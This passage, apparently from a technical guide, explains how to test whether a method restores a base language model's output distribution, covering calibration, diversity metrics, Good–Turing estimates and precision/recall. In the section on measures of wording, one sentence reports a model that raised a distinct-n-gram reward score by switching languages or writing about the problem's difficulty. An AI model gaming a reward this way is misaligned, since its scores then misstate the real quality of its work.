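A more serious flaw is that a test with only one response per prompt can miss total mode collapse. A model that has memorised one story from the base model for each prompt, and repeats it in every run, would still pass because its ranks would spread evenly across 100 prompts. To catch this, the tester can draw 20 responses to each of a few prompts and check that the ranks also spread out within each prompt.

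### Calibration against human text

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives a 10% probability happen 10% of the time. Papers on language models use the word in at least two senses, and showing that a model is calibrated in one sense doesn't show that it is calibrated in the other.

In the first sense, the events are tokens in *held-out* text, human writing that the model did not see in training. The tester runs the model on the text and collects, for example, 2,000 cases in which the model gave some token a probability near 0.10. In about 200 of them, that token should be the one the author wrote.

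Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Full-ECE*, explain why the cases have to include different tokens. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, 71% of the vocabulary appeared ten times or fewer, which is too few to check each token separately. They therefore sort all the probabilities at every position into bins, whichever token they belong to. For each bin, they compare the average probability with the share of tokens that came next. The gap between the two, measured across all bins, fell steadily during the pre-training of a 7-billion-parameter model.

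*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why learning to predict text should make a model calibrated. Suppose a model gives 70% to a class of continuations that occur only 60% of the time. Lowering those probabilities would reduce its log loss. Pre-training minimises log loss, so it will probably make this simple improvement, provided the model can recognise when it is overconfident. Training that maximises a reward does not push the model towards this correction.

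The tester runs the base, chat and recovered models on the same held-out human text and compares their results bin by bin. The text is only a common reference, so the recovered model should reproduce the base model's errors on it. The tester should also count the token the author actually wrote as the correct answer. *Predict the Next Word* (2024) instead used the answer most people gave, and found calibration errors of 0.50 and 0.40 for two distributions built from people's own answers, compared with 0.14 for the language model. The human distributions scored worse because this method counts people's real disagreement about the next word as error.

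### Calibration of answers

In the second sense, the events are correct answers to questions. Among the answers a model gives a probability of 70%, about 70% should be right. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) warns against treating this as a rule for how often a model should produce each answer, because a model gets the most questions right by always giving its most likely answer.

A *reliability table* groups answers by their probability and compares each group with its accuracy. Here is an invented one for 1,000 questions.

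| Model | Average probability | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.90 | 400 | 356 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Base | 0.70 | 300 | 213 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Base | 0.50 | 300 | 147 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Chat | 0.98 | 800 | 624 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Chat | 0.70 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of questions in each group. It is 0.01 for the base model and $0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.15$, or 0.19, for the chat model. The chat model gets more questions right, 734 against 716, but its probabilities are a much less reliable guide to which answers to trust.

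When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published the model's calibration error on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The error was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 afterwards. Few developers have published similar results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked at the reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

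Recent figures therefore come from open models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the error on MMLU for six pairs of base and chat models, using the probabilities of all four options. The paper tested each chat model both with the base model's prompt and with its own chat template.

| Model | Base | Chat, base model's prompt | Chat, own template |
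|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.19 when the chat model's weights replaced the base model's, and to 0.22 when the template was added. Removing the template therefore recovers only a small part of the base model's calibration. The increase also varies a lot between models, so a calibration test has a much larger difference to detect in Gemma 3 4B than in Llama 3.1 70B.

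*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports larger changes on a harder version of the test. The error rose from 0.02 to 0.64 for Gemma 3 4B and from 0.06 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5 7B, while accuracy barely changed. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found overconfidence after instruction tuning in several open models that were tuned on different data.

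Calibration seems to depend on the type of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the one trained only to imitate example answers was much better calibrated than the one also trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Their theory predicts this, because imitation training still minimises log loss.

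Their method also works for a tester who can't see token probabilities. They drew 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning (such as "Paris" and "It's Paris"), and took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. By this measure, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. Many of the chat models were poorly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

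Rescaling and question wording can both distort the comparison. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found that chat models usually put more of their probability on the valid options than base models did. Rescaling the probabilities of the four options to add up to 1 hides this difference, so a report should also give their total before rescaling. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrasing than its base model, so a tester should average over several wordings of each question.

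### Why a calibrated model may not match the base

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't depend on the question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain that a model has no calibration error if it always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time.

A recovered model can be perfectly calibrated without matching the base model's probabilities. Suppose half the letters in a set of stories bring good news and half bring bad news. The next word is "laughed" after 70% of the good letters and 10% of the bad ones, and "wept" after the rest. The base model has learned these probabilities, but the recovered model gives "laughed" 0.40 after every letter. The recovered model is perfectly calibrated because "laughed" follows 40% of letters overall, yet its probability differs from the base model's by 0.30 on every prompt. Log loss detects this difference, since it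 is about 0.2 nats higher for the recovered model.

Developers can also repair calibration after post-training. According to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), a widely used method is temperature scaling, which chooses one temperature so that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. This can repair calibration without restoring the diversity the chat model lost.

Suppose that, for each question, the base model assigns four answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, and each answer is right exactly that often. Post-training raises the first probability to 0.99 and lowers the other three to 0.0033 each. At a temperature of 2.93, the chat model's probabilities become 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10.

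| Answer | Base | Chat | Chat after rescaling | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 70% |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.0033 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Third | 0.04 | 0.0033 | 0.10 | 4% |
| Fourth | 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.10 | 1% |

The top answer is now calibrated. The other three are too when the tester pools them, because answers given 10% are right 10% of the time on average. The calibration error is zero, but the rescaled model is 0.15 from the base in total variation distance. It gives the plausible second answer and the implausible fourth one the same 10% probability. Changing the temperature can't separate them, because the chat model gives them equal probabilities. Scoring the base model's samples also reveals the mismatch, since their average negative log probability is 0.17 nats higher under the rescaled model than under the base.

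Long texts add another difficulty, even if post-training only sharpened the base distribution. Cao and colleagues point out that applying a temperature to whole texts would require summing the probabilities of every possible text, which isn't feasible. Ordinary samplers apply it one token at a time, which generally gives a different distribution. A temperature that calibrates one-letter answers may therefore do little to restore diversity in stories.

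Some repairs improve calibration without changing the distribution of answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed chat models an answer and asked them to rate their confidence in it. When the answer appeared in the user's message instead of the model's own, the calibration error was lower by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how the researchers asked for the rating. Only the confidence ratings changed, so a model that always gives the same answer would still do so.

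The base model isn't always well calibrated, either. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason step by step through mathematics problems, the most common answer was often right but appeared in too few of the samples, so the models were underconfident. A recovered model should be underconfident on the same problems. The Gemma 3 27B base model has a calibration error of 0.10 on MMLU, so a recovered version with an error of 0.02 would be better calibrated than the base model but wouldn't match it.

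## Separating varied wording from varied content

A chat model can tell the same story in new words every time. Its outputs then have high *lexical diversity* (variation in wording) but low *semantic diversity* (variation in meaning). Log loss doesn't separate the two, because two wordings of one plot are different texts with different probabilities. The tester has to measure wording and meaning separately to find out whether a recovery method has brought back the base model's range of stories or only more ways to phrase the same ones.

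### Two sets of story openings

Each set below has six openings of seven words.

| One plot in six wordings | Three plots told twice |
|---|---|
| Ruth inherited a house from her aunt. | Ruth inherited a house from her aunt. |
| Her aunt's will left Ruth a home. | Ruth inherited a home from her aunt. |
| Ruth's late aunt bequeathed her a house. | The ship sank an hour before dawn. |
| An aunt's house became Ruth's by inheritance. | The boat sank an hour before dawn. |
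| When Auntie died, Ruth received her home. | A stranger knocked on the kitchen door. |
| Ruth fell heir to her aunt's house. | A stranger tapped on the kitchen door. |

The first set scores as more diverse than the second on measures of wording but less diverse on measures of meaning. The embedding distances and Vendi scores are based on assumed embedding similarities of 0.9 for two openings that share a plot and 0.7 for two that don't.

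| Measure | One plot, six wordings | Three plots, told twice |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct two-word sequences | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Two-word overlap with the other openings | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Clusters of meaning | 1 | 3 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Vendi score | 1.52 | 2.25 |

### Measures of wording

*Distinct-n* is the share of word sequences of length $n$ that are different from one another:

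$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

Each set has 36 two-word sequences. In the first set, 33 are distinct, since only "a house", "her aunt's" and "aunt's house" appear twice. In the second set, 24 are distinct.

*Self-BLEU* uses BLEU, a score designed for comparing a machine translation with a human one. The tester takes each output in turn and finds the share of its $n$-word sequences that also appear in the other outputs. With $p_n$ for that share, the score is

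$$\text{BLEU} = b\,(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $b$ is a penalty for short outputs. The average over all outputs is self-BLEU, and a high value means low diversity. The overlap row in the table is the average of $p_2$ alone.

To calculate the *compression ratio*, the tester joins all the outputs into one file, compresses it with a program such as gzip, and divides the original size by the compressed size. Repeated phrases compress well, so a high ratio means low diversity.

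All three measures depend on length. Common words such as "the" keep coming back as a text grows, so distinct-n falls even if the writing is just as varied. Karouzos and colleagues used a corrected version, *expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams* (EAD), which divides the number of different sequences by the number expected from random draws. For $C$ draws from $V$ equally likely sequences, that number is

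$$V\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]$$

Real words are far from equally likely, so the correction is only approximate. Comparing the same number of outputs, cut to the same length, is still safer.

Nonsense also scores well, because a list of random words has almost no repeated sequences. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes a model trained on maths problems with a reward for distinct four-word sequences. The model often raised its score by switching to another language or writing about how difficult the problem was.

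### Measures of meaning

The most common semantic measure is the average distance between embeddings:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of output $i$, and the cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. Of the 15 pairs of openings in the second set, three share a plot and are 0.10 apart, and the other 12 are 0.30 apart, so the average distance is 0.26.

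Clustering by *mutual entailment* replaces distances with a yes-or-no judgement. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar used it in 2023 to measure how uncertain a model is about its answer. A classifier judges whether one text follows from another, and two outputs go into the same cluster only if each follows from the other. The tester takes the outputs one at a time, compares each with a member of every existing cluster, and starts a new cluster when none matches. If $q_j$ is the share of outputs in cluster $j$, then

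$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_j q_j \ln q_j\right)$$

is the *effective number* of meanings. It is 1 for the first set and 3 for the second.

Mutual entailment is strict. "Ruth inherited a house from her aunt" doesn't imply that the aunt made a will, so a careful classifier could split the first set. Nearly every pair of whole stories would fail, because each story has details the other lacks. For longer texts, the tester should compare one-sentence plot summaries instead.

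The *Vendi score* estimates an effective number without clustering. The tester puts the similarities between all $n$ outputs in a matrix, divides it by $n$ and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1. The score is

$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Identical outputs have one eigenvalue of 1 and a Vendi score of 1, while $n$ completely dissimilar outputs score $n$. The second set's eigenvalues are 0.783, 0.083 (twice) and 0.017 (three times), so its score is 2.25. If the embedding model gave pairs of openings a similarity of 1 when they shared a plot and 0 otherwise, the score would be 3. The score therefore isn't a count of plots, and scores from different embedding models aren't comparable.

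Incoherent text can also raise the semantic scores. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that noisy or irrelevant content can look semantically diverse. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) saw this on open-ended programming tasks. By embedding distance, a Llama 3.1 base model looked more diverse than its tuned versions, although very few of its programs were valid.

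### How far to trust the measures

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested the measures on sets similar to the two above. They asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt, making their content as different as possible, then to choose one and rephrase it five times. For each of three tasks, they collected 100 sets of each kind and found the cut-off score on each measure that best separated the two kinds. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

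| Measure | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Completions of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Embedding distance (Sentence-BERT) | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings of diversity | 95% | 81% | 89% |

These figures are somewhat inflated because the cut-off was chosen to work best on the same sets it was tested on. Even so, distinct-n was wrong about a third of the time on two of the tasks.

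Tevet and Berant varied a model's temperature and checked which diversity measures followed it. The rank correlation with temperature was between 0.76 and 0.91 for distinct-n and between 0.69 and 0.81 for human ratings. They concluded that temperature mostly changes a text's form, not its content. If a recovery method raises distinct-n and little else, it may be doing no more than a higher temperature would.

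In pilot tests, human raters gave low diversity scores to sets of poor-quality responses, so Tevet and Berant had them first rate the quality of one response and then ignore quality when scoring diversity. Raters also struggled with more than ten responses at a time.

Embedding models have changed since 2020, and these sets contained short texts written by people. To repeat the experiment on current material, a tester can take one base output, have a chat model paraphrase it 20 times, and compare the paraphrases with 20 independent base outputs. A measure that can't separate the two sets will not detect a chat model that rewords one story.

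### What post-training does to each kind

Early evidence suggested that post-training reduces diversity in both wording and meaning. In 2023 Kirk and colleagues tuned 7-billion-parameter models to summarise text. According to Shypula and colleagues, the summaries were less varied in both respects after reinforcement learning than after training on examples alone.

Karouzos and colleagues' earlier paper, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), has similar results for Llama 3.1 8B. The model was trained on summaries of online posts, then summarised news articles. Reinforcement learning lowered its score for varied sentence structure from 0.86 to 0.63 and its semantic score from 0.46 to 0.21. When the training examples also came from the news domain, the semantic score was about 0.30 with or without reinforcement learning. Both studies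 start from a model already trained on examples, so their figures don't measure how far the models had moved from their base models.

Karouzos and colleagues found that the final Olmo 3 models varied their content less than the base model did, but varied their wording at least as much. With 16 outputs per prompt, the Vendi score, which measures variety of content, fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the final models, while EAD, which measures variety of wording, stayed level or rose. On story writing, EAD more than tripled in the reasoning model, while the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Part of the rise in EAD may come from the base model repeating itself at the low temperature of 0.6.

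The effect of preference tuning on wording also depends on the task. Shypula and colleagues found that it reduced lexical diversity in programs but was linked to greater lexical diversity in creative writing. For creative writing, then, a recovery method may need to make the chat model's wording less varied to match the base model.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct outputs, 83% of the narrowing remained on a test of following instructions, but less than 10% remained on a set of programming problems. When Shypula and colleagues counted only valid outputs that differed in meaning, preference-tuned models scored higher than their base models because many more of their outputs were valid. This measure suits someone who wants usable ideas. In a recovery check, however, the base model's failures are part of the target, so the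 tester should also report diversity without a quality filter.

### Counting different answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counted how many responses differed in meaning. It gave 20 chat models 1,100 prompts that invite many answers and drew ten independent responses to each prompt from each model at temperature 1. A classifier trained on 1,000 human judgements then grouped the responses, treating two as different if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 different responses out of ten and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. Smaller models often scored higher. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 averaged 5.66, while the 27-billion-parameter version averaged 3.03.

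The classifier agreed with human judgement on 79% of 100 test pairs, though the paper's appendix gives 71%. Errors of that size matter when scores are low. If a classifier wrongly separated one in five equivalent pairs, and its errors were independent, it would count ten paraphrases of one answer as about two different answers on average.

NoveltyBench didn't test base models, so its scores can't show what post-training removed. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 chat models for a story beginning "Once upon a time" and had the base models continue from the same words. Another language model labelled each story on eight attributes, including location, genre and the main character's name, and the researchers averaged the entropies of the labels. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger chat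 models wrote less varied ones. Asking a chat model for several stories at once increased the variety, but not to the base models' level.

Springer and colleagues also trained their own models. With their method, the model first writes short tags for things like topic and setting, then writes a story to fit them. Average entropy was 8.56 for a 2.5-billion-parameter base model, 6.88 after ordinary instruction tuning, and 8.30 with their method, which therefore closed about 85% of the entropy gap. But similar entropy scores, here or elsewhere, don't show that the stories are ones the base model would write.

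### One metaphor, many small alternatives

The dispute over *Artificial Hivemind* shows how much a summary score can hide. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a prompt was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. In the paper's best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings showed two prominent groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

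Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, questioned both the scale and the two groups. Jiang and colleagues had set the scale using responses to unrelated prompts, which had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, though they note in the current version of their paper that this isn't a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas. Pairs of these responses had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some homogeneity remained, but less than the original comparison suggested.

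To check the two groups, Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. In 2,150 responses from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river, only 3.3% used weaving, and the rest were spread across many rarer comparisons. Their own 750 responses from 15 other models had a distribution of the same shape, with a river in 80.5%. An effective number near two can come from two equally common metaphors or from one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, so the shares are needed to tell which is the case.

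Neither paper compared the models with their base models. Rivers are also a very old human metaphor for time, so a base model might favour them too.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested prompts that ask for originality, on 12 topics. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery raised one embedding measure of a single model's diversity from 17.4 to 28.9. The effective number of ideas, pooled across models, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that could be due to chance. Among responses that could be classified, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the share of responses that couldn't be classified roughly doubled. A prompt that makes a chat model sound less conventional can improve an embedding score without adding many new ideas.

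### Matching the base model's meanings

Each score should be compared with the base model's score on the same prompts. A score above the base model's is also a mismatch. For example, in *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) scaled up the weights that seemed specific to creative prompts in six chat models. On a test that asks for ten words as unrelated as possible, the altered models reached the 94th percentile of human scores on average. The changes increased semantic distance, but the researchers did not use a base model as the target.

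As with entropy, the scores can be equal even when the outputs' distributions differ. Suppose that, on one prompt, the base model produces the house plot in 50% of runs, the ship plot in 30% and the stranger plot in 20%.

| Outputs | House | Ship | Stranger | Three other plots | Effective number | Distance from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 | 2.80 | 0 |
| One plot | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
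| Even split | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 3.00 | 0.17 |
| Reversed | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0 | 2.80 | 0.30 |
| New plots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 2.80 | 1.00 |

The last column is total variation distance, calculated on plots instead of texts. With 200 outputs in each set, the noise floor is about 0.05, so the even split's distance of 0.17 would still be distinguishable from noise.

To make this comparison, the tester can:

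1. Write a list of plots from a separate batch of base outputs, with extra categories for "other" and "incoherent".
2. Mix fresh base outputs with the recovered ones, cut them to the same length and hide which is which.
3. Have one judge, human or model, assign every output to a category.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets of shares, and compare it with the noise floor.

The tester needs to sort both sets of outputs into the same categories. If the sets are clustered separately, "cluster 3" in one may contain different plots from "cluster 3" in the other. MAUVE avoids this by clustering the sets together, but its clusters may not correspond to plots. The tester also needs to read the outputs in the "other" category, since both models could have 20% of their outputs there and share none of the plots.

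An error-prone judge makes the two sets look more alike. If the judge picks a category at random for 20% of the outputs, every distance shrinks by a fifth, so the reversed model's 0.30 becomes 0.24. The tester can estimate the error rate by labelling a sample by hand.

Once the plots match, the tester can compare wording within each plot. A method might produce the house story in half of its runs, as the base model does, but use the same sentence every time. Distinct-n is useful here because the outputs already share a meaning. If the base model's house stories score 0.9 and the recovered ones score 0.3, the method has restored the plots but not the base model's variety of wording.

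## Checking the rare continuations

A list of plots covers only the kinds of story that turn up in a few hundred samples. The base model also writes stories that appear once in a thousand runs, or once in a million, and there may be a great many of them. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, explain that language normally includes many rare sentences, because people keep producing new ones. Together, rare continuations can hold much of the probability.

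Rare continuations make up the *tail* of the distribution, which is the hardest part to recover because sharpening affects it most. In the toy case, sharpening more than doubled the probability of "laughed" but divided the probability of "sang" by about eight billion.

### Why an average distance can miss the tail

For the surname prompt "The new chemistry teacher was called Mrs", suppose the base model gives ten common surnames a probability of 0.06 each and 400 rare ones 0.001 each, so the rare names together have 40% of the probability. A recovery method that produces the ten common names equally often and never produces any others has a true total variation distance of 0.40 from the base model.

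With 200 samples from each model, the measured distance averages about 0.41. But two sets of 200 base samples are about 0.43 apart on average, because each set contains about 73 of the rare names and the two share only about 13. So a method that has lost 40% of the base model's probability scores slightly better than the base model does against itself.

Counting the distinct names reveals this failure, because the base set has more than 80 and the recovered set has ten. But if a method produced 400 rare names different from the base model's, the count wouldn't show the problem.

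### How many samples it takes

The chance that $n$ independent samples all miss a continuation with probability $p$ is $(1-p)^n$.

| Probability | Chance that 200 samples miss it | Samples needed to see it with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Under 0.01% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 13% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 82% | About 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 98% | About 30,000 |

The last column is roughly $3/p$. Conversely, if a continuation never appears in $n$ samples, its probability could still be as high as about $3/n$. After 200 samples without a "Tanaka", the tester can't rule out a probability of 1.5%.

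Seeing a continuation once doesn't show how likely it is. If a method has halved a probability of 0.001, the tester would need about 47,000 samples from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 0.05 level. That is seldom worth doing for one rare surname, so it makes more sense to measure the tail as a whole.

### The Good–Turing estimate

The *missing mass* of a sample is the total probability of everything that the sample doesn't contain. The *Good–Turing estimate* of it is very simple:

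$$\hat{m} = \frac{n_1}{n}$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of continuations that appear exactly once (*singletons*), and $n$ is the number of samples. The statistician I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and largely credited Alan Turing, who had developed it while working on the Enigma code. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details.

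*Forking* (2026) gives the identity behind this check. A continuation with probability $p$ appears exactly once in $n$ draws with probability $n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1}$. Dividing by $n$ leaves $p\,(1-p)^{n-1}$, which is the chance that $n-1$ draws miss the continuation and the next draw produces it. Summing this over all continuations gives the chance that the next draw produces one not yet seen.

Suppose that, on a prompt with a longer tail, 1,000 base samples contain 320 surnames that appear once, while 1,000 recovered samples contain 40. The base model then gives an estimated 0.32 of its probability to names that haven't appeared in its sample, compared with 0.04 for the recovered model. The standard errors are around 0.02 and 0.01, so chance can't explain the difference. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews a bound on the estimate's error that shrinks in proportion to one over the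 square root of the sample size.

The identity holds for one prompt at a time, so the tester should calculate the estimate separately for each. It also needs independent calls, because a chat model that writes a list and avoids repeating itself produces only singletons, which makes its estimated missing mass 1. Whole stories give an estimate of 1 for both models because no story comes up twice, so the tester has to use short answers or plot labels. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) points out that the estimator does worse than ordinary frequencies on items that appear often, so the tester should use ordinary frequencies for common answers.

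The estimate shows how much probability is in the tail but not what the tail contains. A chat model at high temperature could also produce 320 singletons, many of them misspellings. The tester should read a sample of the singletons from each model and compare how many are plausible surnames.

An extension of the method predicts how many new items further sampling would reveal. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses the numbers of items seen once, twice and so on to estimate how much of a language model's knowledge hasn't yet appeared in its outputs. Its experiments extrapolate to about 100 times the original sample, which relies heavily on the unseen items behaving like the rare ones already seen. Drawing more samples is safer when practical.

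### Coverage, precision and recall

*Coverage* is the share of the base model's probability that falls on continuations the recovered model also produces. The tester estimates it by drawing fresh base samples and counting how many match something in the recovered set. Even a perfect recovery would score below 100%. In the surname example, 1,000 draws from the base model miss about 32% of its probability, so a perfect recovery would cover about 68% of the fresh samples. If the recovered set covers only 50%, it falls about 18 percentage points short of a perfect recovery.

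*Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2024) adapts two measures from work on image generators. *Recall*, which is the same as coverage, is the share of the reference distribution that falls on texts the tested model can produce. *Precision* is the share of the tested model's distribution that falls on texts the reference can produce. In a recovery check, the base model is the reference. Low recall means that the method has lost some of the base model's continuations, and low precision means that it has added some that the base model cannot produce.

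Taken literally, these definitions fail for language models, which give every token at least a tiny probability. The collapsed toy model can produce "sang" in principle, so its recall would be 1. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, therefore use a version that compares probabilities. With $p$ for the base model and $q$ for the recovered one, precision and recall at a chosen ratio $\lambda$ are

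$$\alpha_\lambda = \sum_y \min(\lambda\, p(y),\, q(y)), \qquad \beta_\lambda = \sum_y \min(p(y),\, q(y)/\lambda)$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$, recall counts a continuation in full if the recovered model gives it at least a tenth of the probability the base model does. At $\lambda = 10$, precision counts a continuation in full if the base model gives it at least a tenth of the probability the recovered model does. At $\lambda = 1$, precision and recall both equal 1 minus the total variation distance.

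| Candidate | Recall ($\lambda = 0.1$) | Overlap ($\lambda = 1$) | Precision ($\lambda = 10$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 0.67 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Never writes "sang" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Offers help in 10% of runs | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reversed | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The reversed model has perfect precision and recall because it never gives a word less than a tenth or more than ten times its base probability. The two scores show whether the model has dropped words or added new ones, but the tester still needs the distance to check whether the proportions are right.

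### Estimating recall for longer texts

Long texts don't repeat, so Le Bronnec and colleagues judge whether two sets overlap by using embeddings:

1. Collect 4,000 texts from each source and embed them all with GPT-2 Large.
2. Reduce the embeddings to the dimensions that hold 90% of their variance.
3. Draw a sphere around each text, just large enough to reach its fourth-nearest neighbour from the same source.
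4. Precision is the share of the tested model's texts that fall inside any reference sphere. Recall is the share of reference texts that fall inside any of the tested model's spheres.

The scores levelled off at around 3,000 texts. When the researchers gave models ten words of web text to continue and used human web text as the reference, chat models had higher precision and lower recall than their base models.

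In another check, the reference set contained news articles about world news and sport. One test set left out sport, and another added business and technology. MAUVE, the cluster-based score, was almost the same for both test sets, but precision and recall distinguished the missing topic from the added ones.

When chat models wrote Wikipedia-style biographies, their recall rose sharply as the prompt included more examples, then levelled off. The researchers think the models drew on the variety in the examples. A method that fills its prompt with samples of base-model text could raise its recall in the same way, so the tester should check the scores on continuations unlike those samples.

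The sphere method is too coarse to check the rarest continuations. A kind of story with probability 0.001 appears about four times in 4,000 texts. Each of those stories has only three others of its kind, so its fourth-nearest neighbour is a different kind of story. Its sphere extends to that neighbour and can therefore include unrelated texts. Even if the method worked perfectly, losing that kind of story would lower recall by only 0.001.

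Raising the temperature does little for recall. Verine and colleagues trained models on a small arithmetic task for which they knew the true distribution. As they raised the temperature, recall improved at first and then fell to zero. On story writing and programming problems, recall barely improved before falling. They attribute this to the added randomness going mainly to unacceptable tokens. Changing the training objective worked better. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on stories, it raised recall from 8.9% to 12.6% with almost no loss of precision.

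### Scoring rare base samples

When the recovered model's probabilities are available, there is a much cheaper test. The tester draws several thousand base samples, keeps the ones with a low base probability, and calculates for each

$$\ln q(y \mid x) - \ln p(y \mid x)$$

This is 0 for every sample if the recovery is perfect. Scoring "Tanaka" once gives its exact probability under the recovered model, whereas sampling might take 3,000 calls to produce the name at all.

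The tester should then group the samples by base probability and average the scores in each group. Suppose the average is −0.1 for surnames with a base probability above 0.01 and −2.3 for those below 0.001. Then the recovered model typically gives the common names about 90% of their base probability and the rare ones about 10%. The rest of its probability must be on names that it writes more often than the base model does. Only the other half of the two-way scoring described earlier would reveal those names.

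A lost tail shows up as scores that get steadily worse as the continuations get rarer. A negative average alone isn't evidence of a lost tail, because the average over all base samples is minus the KL divergence, and any mismatch makes that negative.

### What top-p removes

Top-p truncation gives the least likely tokens at each step a probability of zero, so a text that requires even one of them will never appear, however many samples you draw. In the earlier example, where truncation removed 5% of the probability at every step, precision stayed at 1 and the difference from the base model was entirely a loss of recall.

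Verine and colleagues counted how much of the vocabulary different top-p settings keep, using a strong language model's predictions.

| Text | Top-p 0.9 | Top-p 0.95 | Top-p 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 0.03% | 0.08% | 8.08% |
| Stories | 3.86% | 7.80% | 24.9% |

For stories, raising top-p from 0.95 to 0.99 restores only 4% of the probability but more than triples the number of possible tokens. A setting that keeps 95% of the probability can therefore exclude most of the tokens a base model might use.

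A service may truncate without telling its users. A tester who has the base model can check for this by finding the base model's top-p set at each step and counting how often the next token is outside it. If 300 of 10,000 tokens in base samples are outside the 0.95 set and none of the recovered tokens are, something is probably removing such tokens. The share for base samples may be well below 5%, because truncation removes less wherever one token is very likely.

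### Estimating very small probabilities

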